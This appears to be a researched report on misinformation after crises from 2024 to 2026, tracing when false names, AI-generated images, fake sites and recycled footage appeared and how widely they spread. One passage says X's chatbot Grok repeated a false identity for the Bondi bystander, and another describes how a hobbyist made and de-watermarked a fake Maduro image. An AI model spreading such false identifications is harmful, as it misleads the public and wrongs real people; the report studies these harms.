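The bystander was Ahmed al Ahmed, a shop owner originally from Syria. A government minister confirmed his name at a press conference by the next day, though the exact hour is unknown. People had guessed at his identity before officials confirmed it. The Journal's *Conspiracies, false identities, and AI feature in misinformation shared after Sydney shooting* found a post with more than 1.9 million views that described him as a young man from the Jewish community. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made the same mistake.

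Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, traced the name "Edward Crabtree" to an article on a site called The Daily, which was registered on the day of the attack to an address in Iceland. The article presented an "exclusive interview" with Crabtree, supposedly a 43-year-old IT worker, from his hospital bed, and claimed that the Australian prime minister had visited him there. Neither Crabtree nor the reporter existed. The article also gave the time of the attack as 2:47 p.m. on Saturday, more than a day before it happened.

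DW places the registration just hours after the shooting, but the exact times of the registration and the article's publication are unknown. Some evidence suggests that AI was used. Marie-Laure Mathot of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF noticed that the reporter's portrait changed each time the page reloaded and that the site had hardly any other working articles. The other headlines all led to the same story about carbon emissions. Mathot concluded only that the site was potentially AI-made. A language model asked for such an interview would readily make up a day and a time, but so might a careless person.

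The order of events is easier to infer. The fictional Crabtree was 43 and had gunshot wounds to his left shoulder and arm. Ahmed was also 43, and his wounds were in the same area, according to relatives and photographs. The most widely viewed post about Crabtree insisted that "his name is not Ahmed", so whoever wrote it had certainly seen reports about the real man. Whoever wrote the article probably had too. If so, Ahmed's name was already circulating when the site published a competing account that replaced a Muslim immigrant with a white Australian.

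### The very large view counts

The Journal reports that this one post had more than 122.5 million views. The article's introduction says "more than 100 million", so the figure is not a one-line misprint, but it is still hard to accept without supporting evidence. The next largest posts with exact figures in the same article had 1.8 and 1.9 million views, and the viral Crabtree post that DW examined had just over 80,000. All the false and unfounded claims about the Southport attacker together gathered 155 million impressions on X in twelve days, so the Crabtree post alone would have had nearly four-fifths as many.

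The number is still possible, because Bondi was a worldwide story and X can show a post to people who follow neither its author nor the subject. Other reporting confirms that the name spread widely, and X's chatbot, Grok, repeated it. But no other account of the case gives a figure that large, so an estimate of the rumour's audience should not rely on it.

Arsen Ostrovsky, a survivor of the Bondi attack, gave television interviews with his face bloodied and his head bandaged. The most successful synthetic picture from Bondi showed a make-up artist applying the blood to Ostrovsky's face, as if he were an actor in a staged attack. The lettering on his T-shirt was garbled, a common fault in AI images. According to Stockwell, a pro-Kremlin network of websites known as Pravda shared the image, and people saw it more than 10 million times on social media. It is not known when the image first appeared,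 but it imitates the interviews, so it must have followed them.

One typed post claiming that the attack was a "false flag", a crime committed to frame an enemy, had 1.8 million views. The comparison with the fabricated picture is loose, because the picture's 10 million covers social media as a whole. Even so, the picture seems to have reached more people with the hoax theory than the best-known typed version did, something that did not happen in Southport.

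*Fake hero and AI lies* (Sciberras, Atkinson and colleagues) describes fakes that imitated officials. In one clip, the prime minister appeared to cancel the visas of all Pakistani nationals. In another, the premier of New South Wales appeared to announce that one gunman was an Indian national, which nobody had confirmed at the time. DW found an AI video of the "culprits" strolling along the beach before the attack. It had more than 270,000 views and came from a TikTok account that regularly posts AI clips. Fake content was still spreading a week later, after the authorities had released details about both men's nationalities.

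### Bend and Wichita

On 15 October 2026 a teenager killed three children and a teacher at an elementary school in Bend, Oregon. At a press conference that day, the police chief described the suspect only as a 16-year-old Bend resident. In a 15-word post the same day, an X user gave a name for the shooter, said police had confirmed it and added "Please spread!" Lead Stories' *Police Did NOT Name 'Tyler Gregory Sternbach'* (2026) found that the police had made no such announcement. *The Washington Post* published the real name on 16 October, citing unnamed sources, and a county spokesperson confirmed it at a press conference that day.

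The clock times of the shooting, the false post and the correction are unknown, as is the post's reach. Lead Stories mentions no picture, document or other support for the claim beyond the user's statement that it came from the police.

Two days after the Bend shooting, a pickup truck drove onto a football pitch in Wichita, Kansas, killing a six-year-old boy and a 35-year-old man. Police said the driver was a 34-year-old woman but did not name her. On 18 October an X user wrongly identified her as a deputy at the county sheriff's office who had nothing to do with the crash. The post gave the driver's correct age and sex, as the Channel3Now article had given the Southport suspect's correct age. Lead Stories' *Law Enforcement Did NOT Name Deputy Rachel Taylor As Suspect* (2026) records that the sheriff's office denied the claim on Facebook the same day.

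The correction came before the driver's real name, which was still unpublished on 19 October. The sheriff's office could rule out its own deputy without revealing who the driver was. Merseyside Police could in principle have ruled out "Ali Al-Shakati" in the same way on the first evening. The "neither confirm nor deny" rule in current English guidance leaves false names uncorrected in order to protect true ones.

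### Faces that AI filled in

After the Kraków shooting of 7 November 2026, which killed six people, the gunman's politics were disputed more than his name. Posts called him a far-left activist, but the interior minister said early on that he was presumably drawn to far-right ideas. Prosecutors had not established a motive by 9 November. By 6 p.m. that day, Wannenmacher (2026), in *Krakau*, had documented several altered pictures. One showed the gunman shaking hands with the interior minister, and another gave him a skull mask and a Ukrainian flag. In a third, someone had used AI to change the print on the T-shirt he wore when police arrested him. Investigators had the real shirt, and a Polish news site published a picture of it.

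A name can be posted in one line of text, but people are likely to ask for proof of a claim about what a dead man believed, and AI editing can fabricate it. The typed claims began on the first night, and the documented altered pictures followed within two days. The pictures may have come later than the claims, but some could be just as old, because the exact times of the shooting and of the first altered picture are unknown.

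Some people who alter faces with AI are sincerely trying to solve a crime. After Charlie Kirk's killing in September 2025, for example, amateur detectives promoted "high-quality" AI versions of the FBI's pictures. In January 2026, after an immigration agent shot a woman dead in Minneapolis, users had AI tools "unmask" him, but the resulting faces were guesses, like the emblems in the Kraków pictures.

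The clock times are unknown in both cases, but the altered face must have followed the first real picture, because a tool can only sharpen a photograph that somebody has already released. It can still appear before the name is known, while people are looking for one. Stockwell reasonably warns that these pictures could lead a crowd to accuse an innocent person, but presents this as a risk, not as a known effect of the Kirk pictures.

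### Evidence or speed

The table sets out the times for the five cases in which fact-checkers or reporters established at least the dates.

| | Southport | Bondi (the bystander) | Bend | Wichita | Kraków |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 29 July 2024, 11:47 | 14 Dec 2025, 18:40 | 15 Oct 2026, time unknown | 17 Oct 2026, time unknown | 7 Nov 2026, time unknown |
| First false claim | "Migrant" by about 14:50; name by 16:49 | Within hours, time unknown | 15 Oct, time unknown | 18 Oct, time unknown | First night, time unknown |
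| First synthetic item | Before 14:47 | Perhaps the fake site, 14 Dec, time unknown | None reported | None reported | By 9 Nov, time unknown |
| First official fact | 17:25 (age and village) | By 15 Dec, time unknown | 15 Oct (age), time unknown | Age and sex, time unknown | Time unknown |
| First correction | About 19:20 (birthplace); midday 30 July (name) | By 15 Dec, time unknown | 16 Oct, time unknown | 18 Oct, time unknown | By 9 Nov, time unknown |
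| Reach | 155 million impressions, all false claims | 122.5 million views for one post, unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for the altered pictures |
| AI needed? | No | Not for the name; it may have hastened the article | No | No | Not for the claim; it made the pictures easier |

Bend and Wichita fit the inference easily. In Southport the false name also spread as text, and the most effective supporting evidence was a screenshot of a real man's mistaken post, which took almost no effort to make. People also made the name seem credible just by writing that the police had confirmed it. The same kind of false claim made a minor rumour about Sunil Tripathi spread widely after the Boston bombing, nine years before generative AI was widely available.

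The Bondi attack fits this pattern least well, because the false name and the evidence for it seem to have appeared together, on the evening of the attack or soon after. Fact-checkers trace the name "Edward Crabtree" to the fabricated article, so no typed rumour seems to have come before it. A typed claim alone might have failed, because people had already heard the name Ahmed and anyone contradicting it needed evidence. When a false name has to compete with a true one, the time needed to launch the rumour includes the time needed to fabricate evidence, so AI that speeds up fabrication also gets the rumour out sooner.

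It is unclear how much time AI saved at Bondi. Registering a web address takes minutes, and a practised writer could invent a short interview in about an hour without help. If AI wrote the article, it saved perhaps an hour, and the rumour then circulated for days. That hour could still matter if it put the article online before the minister's press conference, but the publication time is unknown. The site's owner also needed only one article to look finished, because most readers saw it in a screenshot that left out the broken links around it.

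## Timelines of wars and disasters where the missing fact was a picture

A false name takes seconds to type with or without AI, but a skilled person needs much longer to make a believable photograph by hand, such as one of a president in custody whom no outsider has seen since his capture. If generative AI makes false content arrive earlier, the effect should be clearest in crises where people know what has happened but cannot yet see it.

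The wait for real pictures is usually short, because witnesses carry phones. It is longer in places bystanders cannot reach, such as a military aircraft, and before a forecast disaster strikes. Even then, an old picture may pass for a new one, so how much AI adds depends on whether recycled content could have filled the gap as quickly. It also matters whether the maker of a synthetic picture meant to deceive, illustrate or joke.

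### An explosion that did not happen

An early example is the synthetic image of smoke near the Pentagon, which spread as breaking news in May 2023. According to press reports at the time, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by only about 0.3 per cent as the image spread and recovered within minutes. A hoaxer did not need a picture to shake the market, since a single sentence posted from the Associated Press's hacked account had done so ten years earlier.

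The fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon created a demand for facts rather than meeting an existing one. Officials could respond quickly because they could see that nothing had blown up. Other fakes have circulated during real events. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* mentions synthetic scenes of aircraft landing at a burning airport in Beirut, which fact-checkers debunked in 2024, when Israel was bombing parts of the city. It also warns that individual case reports cannot show how common such fakes are.

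### The capture of Maduro, by the clock

The first explosions sounded in Caracas shortly before 2 a.m. (1 a.m. in Washington) on Saturday 3 January 2026, according to Agence France-Presse's *US attacks on Venezuela*. Footage of helicopters and missiles against the night sky soon appeared on social media, so there was little need for fake footage of the bombing. Some people posted old clips anyway. CBS News' *Altered and misleading images proliferate on social media after Maduro's capture* found that one video of a supposed strike had been online since June 2025, though the hour it resurfaced is unknown.

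Hardly anyone except the American forces could have photographed the capture of Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced it on Truth Social at 4:21 a.m. Washington time. CJR's *When to Publish News of War* (2026) summarises reporting that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had learned of the mission shortly before it began but held the story to avoid endangering the troops. Shortly before a press conference at 11 a.m., Trump posted what seems to be the first genuine photograph, which showed Maduro in a grey tracksuit, blindfolded and shackled, on board an American warship. By then, people had known of the capture for about six and a half hours without a real picture of it, and reporters still had to verify the one Trump posted.

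The best-known fake appeared within the first 20 minutes of that period. Its maker, an "AI video art enthusiast" in Spain who goes by Ian Weber, told the news agency AFP how he made it in an interview published as The Star's *'Never expected this'* (2026). He asked the image generator in Google's Gemini for a grainy photo of Maduro detained by American assault forces, using a prompt that is ten words long in English translation. He then cropped out the visible watermark and posted the image on X, where he had fewer than 78 followers.

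The picture began to spread almost at once. The American activist Benny Johnson posted it on Facebook, and users shared his post 14,000 times, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien found copies in Spanish, Italian, French and Polish. The Portuguese party Chega and a Polish member of the European Parliament shared it, and one Spanish post drew 2.6 million views.

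The doctored photographs of Hurricane Sandy had been on Twitter for about 12 hours before they went viral. Weber's picture spread without that delay, perhaps because so many people were looking for exactly this picture and because X now shows posts to people who do not follow their authors. Since the audience was already there, the minutes that AI saved did help the fake reach people sooner.

At about 6:30 a.m., somebody posted a video, generated from a fake photograph, of soldiers leading Maduro off an aircraft. CBS News points out that this was 12 hours before it reported that a person in shackles had been seen leaving the plane that carried him to New York. The clip was a fake version of an event that had not yet happened. But Trump's genuine photograph of Maduro came out less than five hours after the clip, so the wait for a real picture was much shorter than 12 hours.

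Fact-checkers responded on the same day. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* lists sources consulted on 3 January, and its introduction still states that no official picture exists, so its fact-checkers probably began work before Trump posted his. They had help from an invisible watermark that Google's tools leave in every image, which survived Weber's cropping. The exact hour of the first correction is unknown. Weber waited until Monday to write under his post that he had made the image with AI, and hardly anyone saw the reply. He told AFP that he had not deleted the original because fact-checkers might need to trace it.

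### Did the picture deceive anyone?

Weber says he wanted to see whether a tiny account could make a picture go viral, and that he never meant to present it as the first photograph of Maduro in custody. His explanation deserves some scepticism, because he asked for a grainy photo and removed the watermark, both of which made the picture more convincing. Other people added the false captions, and many of them probably believed what they wrote.

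People who took the image for real were largely right about the news. American forces had Maduro in custody, and agents of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) escorted him, as the lettering on one soldier's uniform in the fake image suggested. But the image got his clothes and age wrong, and it showed his escorts in military fatigues, which the real agents were not wearing.

A skilled retoucher could have made a similar picture within the six and a half hours, but probably not in 20 minutes. With AI, Weber needed no skill beyond writing the request. AI mainly mattered because it let someone who might otherwise have posted nothing have a fake ready when demand was highest.

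Recycled content could not easily show Maduro under arrest, because no archive held such a picture and an old one could pass for it only if it hid the man's face. The nearest substitute was a photograph of a prisoner with a sack over his head, which gathered 30,000 likes on X. Press reports identify the prisoner as Saddam Hussein after his capture in 2003, according to NDTV's *AI Deepfakes, Old Images Fuel Misinformation After Maduro's Capture*, though CBS News could not confirm this independently.

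### Crowds that did not celebrate

Many of the other fakes were about Venezuelans' reactions to the news. Venezuelans abroad celebrated openly, but a journalist in Caracas told DW that people there were too frightened to celebrate or protest. Unlike Weber's image, a picture of jubilant crowds in Caracas was therefore false about something politically important.

The most successful synthetic video strings together clips of weeping and grateful Venezuelans. The earliest copy PolitiFact could find went up on TikTok on 3 January, from an account that had posted other AI videos, including fake clips of Trump. An X account with a large audience then reposted it, as did X's owner, Elon Musk. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien put its views at 5.6 million. DW describes a synthetic celebration video, possibly the same one, with another 4.5 million views on Instagram.

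Old footage spread just as widely. The Journal counted more than 5.7 million views on posts that presented a crowd greeting a football team in 2017 as a celebration of the capture. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones shared a video that had 2 million views by 5 January, but PolitiFact found that it showed a 2024 protest against election fraud. Trump reposted a clip of people running through the streets in their underwear. They were students at a Californian university, taking part in a regular tradition the month before. Supporters of Maduro also shared footage of a November 2025 march, relabelled as a show of loyalty to him, which had more than a million views.

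The times of most of these posts are unknown, so it is unclear whether the recycled crowds or the synthetic ones came first. Either kind could have appeared within minutes. Cheering crowds with Venezuelan flags look much alike, and users had years of real protests and parades to choose from. AI saved them little time, but it let them add close-ups of old women thanking Trump, which they could not have found in an archive.

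A false claim that American forces had bombed the mausoleum of former president Hugo Chávez fell somewhere between these examples. Somebody had used AI to add damage to a genuine 2013 photograph of the building. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, was among those who repeated the claim. On the Monday, the foundation named after Chávez responded with a video of the intact building in which someone held up a phone showing Sunday's date. The response took about two days because somebody had to go and film the building.

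### Seven items and 14 million views

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, counted seven "fabricated, misrepresented" images and videos of the operation, which together had more than 14 million views on X in under two days. AFP's report of the count, carried by NDTV, does not separate synthetic items from recycled ones, so the views cannot all be attributed to AI fakes. A picture of Maduro in white pyjamas on a military aircraft, which NewsGuard identified as AI-made, had 4.6 million views. If it was among the seven, it accounted for about a third of the total.

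The Spanish copy of Weber's picture, the pyjama picture and the weeping crowd, all synthetic, had about 12.8 million views between them, compared with about 8.7 million for the football crowd, the 2024 protest and the relabelled march. The counts come from different dates, and fact-checkers chose these items because they were popular or striking. Even so, the counts suggest that synthetic content took a large share of the audience, perhaps more than half, unlike in the case of the false claims about the Southport attacker. An Instagram creator whose watermark appeared on another fake boasted that it had 7.6 million views on Facebook, according to AAP's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*. Nobody seems to have checked his figure, but if it is right, the synthetic share could be larger still.

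NewsGuard analyst Chiara Vercellone said that many of the visuals were harder to expose because they did not drastically distort the facts. Some were plainly jokes, such as a clip of Maduro and Trump dancing in the Oval Office. Venezuelan state television broadcast an AI animation in which a child tells the story of the capture, according to AFP's report in Digital Journal. The animation was propaganda, but few viewers could have mistaken it for a recording. The Journal thought that many of the fake videos were posted to amuse people or earn money, even if their captions presented them as evidence that Venezuelans wanted a change of government.

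Russian influence networks also began posting within hours. *How Russia's influence machine mobilized immediately after Maduro's capture* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group that tracks such operations, describes how one account linked to a network called Storm-1516 posted an AI video as evidence of protests against Maduro, while another exposed it as a fake. DFRLab calls this a saturation strategy, which serves more to dilute the discussion than to promote any one story, and which helped obscure Russia's failure to protect an ally. The posts it reviewed had hundreds of thousands of views in total, far fewer than the single picture by a hobbyist with 78 followers.

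Many competing fakes can also lead people to doubt real pictures. Tal Hagin, an analyst who helped trace Weber's picture, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that someone who has seen Maduro in custody in five different outfits may conclude that all the pictures are fake. He had also seen people dismiss genuine videos as AI because they did not want them to be true. This doubt is the audience's side of the liar's dividend, and a genuine photograph that appears late is especially vulnerable to it because people already know the fakes.

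### A video posted while the bombs were falling

Evin prison in Tehran holds many of Iran's political prisoners. Israel bombed it on 23 June 2025, during its war with Iran, and the strike lasted from 11:17 a.m. to 12:18 p.m. local time, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. At 11:52 a network of fake accounts began posting about explosions in the area, before the first media reports. At 12:05, while the attack was still under way, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video that supposedly showed the strike. Several news outlets shared the video as genuine.

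*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, judges that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. The attribution rests partly on timing, since someone who didn't know Israel's plans could hardly have been ready so soon. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the network had more than 50 fake accounts, many with AI-generated profile pictures.

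This is the clearest case of a deliberate deceiver using AI to get ahead of the news. It is weaker evidence that AI made the speed possible, because the published times fit two accounts. If the operators knew about the strike beforehand, as the researchers believe, they could have prepared the video days earlier by any method. Their advance knowledge would then have let them publish early, and AI would have saved them money and effort. If they made the video after the first bombs fell, they had 48 minutes, and it is hard to see how they could have finished it without AI.

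The post with the video had just over 46,000 views and 3,500 likes, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims*. Many more people may have seen the video through news outlets. Within 90 minutes the network was urging people in Tehran to march on the prison and free the inmates, and telling them that the attack had ended and the area was safe. Anybody who believed this could have walked into a bombed prison complex full of armed guards. The claim that the area was safe was made in text, so the video contributed at most by making the accounts that posted it seem well informed.

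It is unknown whether recycled footage of the prison was already circulating, or when the first genuine pictures appeared. AI videos of missile strikes came from both sides during the war, but the number in people's feeds may partly reflect how much AI content they were already seeing that month. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, searched TikTok for 13 popular hashtags, such as #health and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the top results contained AI imagery, and only about half of that was labelled. The hashtags covered a few topics over a few days, so the results don't establish a normal rate for TikTok as a whole.

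### Waves, floods and rubble

When tsunami alerts went out across the Pacific in July 2025, people wanted pictures of waves that had not yet arrived. Until the waves reached land, there was no genuine footage of them to compete with the AI videos that Beaty described. Recycled footage could have competed, since hours of film survive from the 2011 tsunami in Japan, and it is unclear which kind appeared first. It is also unclear why people made the AI videos. Whatever their intent, a fake video of the wave could mislead people who were deciding whether to leave the coast, because they knew from the official warning that a wave was coming but could not see how big it was.

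The evidence on the false flood reports in China in July 2026 is thin. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* reports that people used AI tools to invent news of floods and other disasters, and that the authorities imposed administrative and criminal penalties on them. It attributes public panic and disrupted emergency work to the rumours. But the summary is AI-generated and gives neither times nor view counts. It also does not distinguish written reports from pictures, so the case does not help show whether AI matters more for images.

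Two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026, less than six months after Maduro's capture. Briceño (2026), in *Fact-checking 5 videos that falsely depict scenes from Venezuela’s earthquakes*, examined five clips that had spread over the following five days and found that all of them came from other events. The tools for making synthetic video were at least as good as in January, but a collapsed building in one country can easily pass for one in another, and there were also real videos of the damage. The five clips show that people with access to AI tools still found old footage good enough, but they don't show that AI fakes were absent, because Briceño may have picked them for being out of context.

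### The couple in Place de la République

On the evening of 17 October 2026, during student protests in France that had turned into riots, the journalist Dominique Rizet told viewers of the news channel BFMTV about a police message he had just read. According to the message, attackers had robbed a couple aged about 80 in Place de la République in Paris and left them almost naked. The channel was showing live pictures of barricades and debris, but none of the couple. Nobody had confirmed the story.

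The next day, 18 October, an X account that posts about conflicts published a picture captioned as a photograph of police helping the couple, Lead Stories found. Watermark checks showed that it was made with OpenAI's tools. It contained two heads without bodies, according to Maldita.es' *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos* (2026), but it still spread. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) reports that one post with an image of the couple had passed 3 million views by 19 October. That day, the Paris prosecutor's office said it had no information to support the alleged assault.

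The first dated correction, *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées... l’IA s’invite* (Loupia, 2026), appeared at 7:15 that morning, about a day and a half after the broadcast. It listed the picture of the couple among several AI images of the protests. Less than two hours later, Leduc (2026) pointed out in *Rumeur ou drame avéré* that the assault itself still had no official confirmation. The picture still circulated after both articles. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) appeared on 21 October, and Summers was still correcting the claim on 26 October in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*.

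The synthetic picture therefore followed the unconfirmed story, which a professional journalist had reported on live television and attributed to the police. AI did not make the rumour start any earlier, but it may have made it far more persuasive, because a photograph seemed to prove that the assault had happened, which nobody had established. The French picture could do more damage than Weber's, despite arriving a day late, because it illustrated a claim that might be false, while Weber's illustrated a fact that the American president had already announced.

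Old footage was already circulating during the French protests. On 7 October, Maldita.es had published a check of old videos that users presented as the student protests of September. But an old photograph could not easily have shown this particular couple. Loupia describes other AI images from the same weeks, including a girl with a badly misspelt placard and the Pink Panther in front of a riot police lorry. The panther was surely a joke or an illustration. The image of the girl made the protesters look ignorant, and viewers had no way to tell that she did not exist. Elected officials and a police union shared such images without checking them.

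### When a missing picture gives AI an advantage

The table compares the four cases with enough recorded times.

| | Maduro in custody | Evin prison | Pacific tsunami alerts | French couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Announced 3 Jan 2026, 4:21 a.m. (Washington) | 23 June 2025, 11:17 a.m. (Tehran) | July 2025, time unknown | Unconfirmed; reported on evening of 17 Oct 2026 |
| First known falsehood | By 4:41 a.m. | 12:05 p.m. | Within minutes of the alerts | The claim itself, if untrue |
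| First synthetic item | By 4:41 a.m. | 12:05 p.m. | Within minutes of the alerts | By 18 Oct |
| First genuine picture | Shortly before 11 a.m. | Time unknown | After the AI videos | None known |
| First correction | 3 Jan, time unknown | Time unknown | Time unknown | 19 Oct, by 7:15 a.m. |
| Reach | 2.6 million views for one post | 46,000 views for the first post | Millions of views for many videos | Over 3 million views for one post |
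| Recycled content first? | No sign of it | Unknown | Unknown | Not for this claim |
| Apparent purpose | An experiment that others passed off as real | To deceive | Unknown | Unknown; it served as evidence for a rumour |

AI seems to matter more when the missing fact is a picture, but mainly when people want to see something specific. Archive footage of a named man in handcuffs or a particular old couple in a certain square is hard to find, but a generator can produce either on request. Old footage of crowds, explosions and rubble is easier to reuse, and in those cases it either drew audiences as large as AI fakes did or was the only kind of fake that fact-checkers reported. AI matters least for claims that people can accept on someone's word, such as a suspect's name.

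The speed of a fake was also a poor guide to its harm in these cases. The fastest fake with a known maker came from a hobbyist and conveyed something broadly true. The operators in the Evin case meant to deceive, but they may have been fast because they knew about the strike in advance. In France, a synthetic picture made an unsupported accusation look proven, but it did so on the second day, when a competent forger could have done the same by hand.

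Officials often decide how long the public waits for a real picture. American forces could have photographed Maduro as soon as they had him, but the public saw no genuine picture for hours after the announcement. Publishing one earlier would have given Weber less opportunity, though the military may have good reasons to withhold photographs. The real picture might have had to appear very early, because Weber's was already circulating 20 minutes after the announcement, and it kept spreading after Trump posted the real one.

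## How much false crisis content is made with AI, and who posts it

The cases in these timelines show what people can do with AI in a crisis, but not how often they do it. Estimating how often requires a large collection of false posts, all selected by the same rule, whether or not people used AI to make them.

### 82,076 misleading posts on X

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, counted AI-generated content among posts that X users had corrected through Community Notes between January 2023 and January 2025. They included all 94,343 notes that raters had found helpful, which covered 82,076 posts. They used a language model, Gemma 3, to identify notes that referred to AI-generated content, and classed a post as AI-generated if it had at least one such note. The model was given the notes rather than the posts because people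 who write notes often mention that a picture is a deepfake.

This method identified 6,024 posts, or 7.33 per cent, as containing AI content. As a check, three people looked at 100 pairs of posts and picked the post in each pair that seemed more likely to be AI-made. They did the same for the other labels the model had assigned, and their average agreement with the model ranged from 83 to 99 per cent across labels. This check can expose wrong labels, but it cannot find AI posts whose notes never mentioned AI.

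The AI posts had 40 per cent more impressions on average than the others. They made up about 7 per cent of the posts and got about 10 per cent of the views. After the researchers allowed for differences in subject, format and the size of the author's following, AI posts still had 12 per cent more impressions, 16 per cent more reposts and 19 per cent more likes.

Gemma 3 also rated how plausible each post would seem to a general audience and how much damage it could do if people believed it. It rated about 77 per cent of the AI posts as low in believability, compared with about 62 per cent of the rest. It rated 38 per cent of the AI posts as low in harm, compared with 28 per cent of the rest, and around 5 per cent of each group as highly harmful. The AI posts were nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment, and less likely to be about politics. The model's input identified the posts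 as misleading, so its ratings may not match what users thought when they saw them.

Accounts that posted AI content were newer and had fewer followers, 596,041 on average compared with 881,884 for the other accounts. Drolsbach and colleagues call these accounts smaller, but their average is still far above the 78 followers of the man who made the Maduro picture. A few huge accounts can raise an average a lot, so many of the accounts may have had much smaller audiences.

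The 7.33 per cent covers misleading posts on every subject, from wars to celebrity jokes, and there is no separate figure for breaking events. The data also predate the cheap, realistic video generators of 2025, so the share today is probably higher.

### Only what somebody noticed

The posts in this collection had more than 168 billion impressions in total, or about two million each on average, so most of them reached a large audience. A post was included only if someone who doubted it wrote a note about it and raters who usually disagree found the note helpful.

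AI posts may pass through this filter more easily than other falsehoods, in which case the count overstates AI's share. People of any politics can agree that a hand in an image has six fingers, but in the first hours after an attack nobody can disprove a typed claim that the unnamed attacker is an asylum seeker. The count understates AI's share if the best fakes fool everyone and never receive a note, or if people cannot tell that a machine wrote a piece of text.

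The collection contains 6,024 AI posts and 76,052 others, but nobody has measured whether note writers catch AI posts more or less readily than other false posts. If they catch AI posts twice as readily, the AI count should be halved relative to the others, which makes the true share 3.8 per cent. If they catch AI posts half as readily, the true share is 13.7 per cent.

The filter may also have affected the other findings. Fakes that users spotted will tend to look less believable than fakes in general. Note writers may notice a post from a small account only after it has done unusually well for its size, which would make AI posts look more viral once the researchers had adjusted for follower numbers. That could explain part of the adjusted advantage, but it is unlikely to explain the larger gap before the adjustment.

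### Fact-checks before and during the Iran war

Fact-checkers' archives cover more recent events. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, sends its fact-checking members a monthly questionnaire about the false content they have dealt with. It had 55 such members when its coordinator described the process to the EESC, an EU advisory body. Between 31 and 34 organisations replied in the months below for which EDMO gives a figure. The figures come from EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025), *Disinformation About the US–Israel War on Iran* (2026) and *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), and from EDMO BELUX (2026), the network's branch for Belgium and Luxembourg. The February and May shares are calculated from the changes EDMO reported a month later.

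| Month | Fact-checks | About AI content | Share | Main events or topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% | 12-day war between Israel and Iran |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% | Ukraine, immigration, the EU |
| February 2026 | Not given | Not given | 17% | War on Iran began on the 28th |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% | American and Israeli war on Iran |
| May 2026 | Not given | Not given | 11% | Not given |
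| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% | Immigration, Ukraine, the World Cup |

The share doubled between the two wars, but crises alone do not explain its changes. It reached a record high in December 2025, when no single crisis dominated, and rose by only three percentage points in March 2026, when 39 per cent of fact-checks were about the Iran war. EDMO attributes the June 2026 rise to a trend for AI videos of football fans, many of them sexualised. A stabbing in Belfast led to rioting that month, but EDMO links it to a rise in false claims about immigration, not to the rise in AI content.

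EDMO does not say how many of the war fact-checks concerned AI, but its totals set an upper limit. In March 2026 there were 665 articles about the war and 338 about AI content on any subject, so at most 51 per cent of the war articles concerned AI. The true share was lower, because some of the AI articles were about Hungary's election. If AI's share of the 1,025 articles on other subjects was 17 per cent, as in February, about 174 of them involved AI. That leaves 164 AI articles about the war, or roughly 25 per cent of the 665. *AI Emerges as a Central Player in the Iran War's Information Battlefield*, published in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi, attributes an estimate of 20 to 25 per cent to analysts.

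By these figures, about three-quarters of the war falsehoods that fact-checkers examined did not involve AI. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026), written in the first week of the war, lists old images and video-game footage passed off as missile strikes, as well as AI visuals.

AI's share of the audience may have been larger. DigiconAsia, a technology news site, cites a BBC Verify estimate that the most popular AI fakes of the war had drawn more than 100 million views. Without a matching total for recycled clips, we cannot turn that into a share. During the 2025 war, European fact-checkers said AI videos of the fighting were the most widely circulated false story of the month, even though only a tenth of their articles concerned AI. EDMO suggests that realistic video had become cheap to make and that real pictures were scarce, partly because Israel had asked people not to publish images of places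 Iran had hit. That fits the Maduro case, but a shortage of real pictures also helps people who post old ones. EDMO's *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026) noted this when military censorship restricted reporting in March 2026.

EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists AI content about floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe in September 2026.

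These figures count articles, so a viral video that ten organisations each debunk may appear ten times. The share also depends on the sample. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers fact-checks from around the world, found AI involved in 278 of 802 claims (35 per cent) in February 2026, twice EDMO's share for the same month. ImageWhisperer's share was 34 per cent in April, so the Iran war, which had begun in the meantime, had no visible effect on it.

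### Fifteen crises with AI in them

In February 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published the best-known British research on the subject, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, by Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald. They counted crises rather than posts, and found that what they call AI information threats played a role in at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025, including Southport and Bondi. The threats they describe include deepfakes, networks of automated accounts, and data poisoning, which means planting material to corrupt what AI models learn. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, they reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and simulated a security incident.

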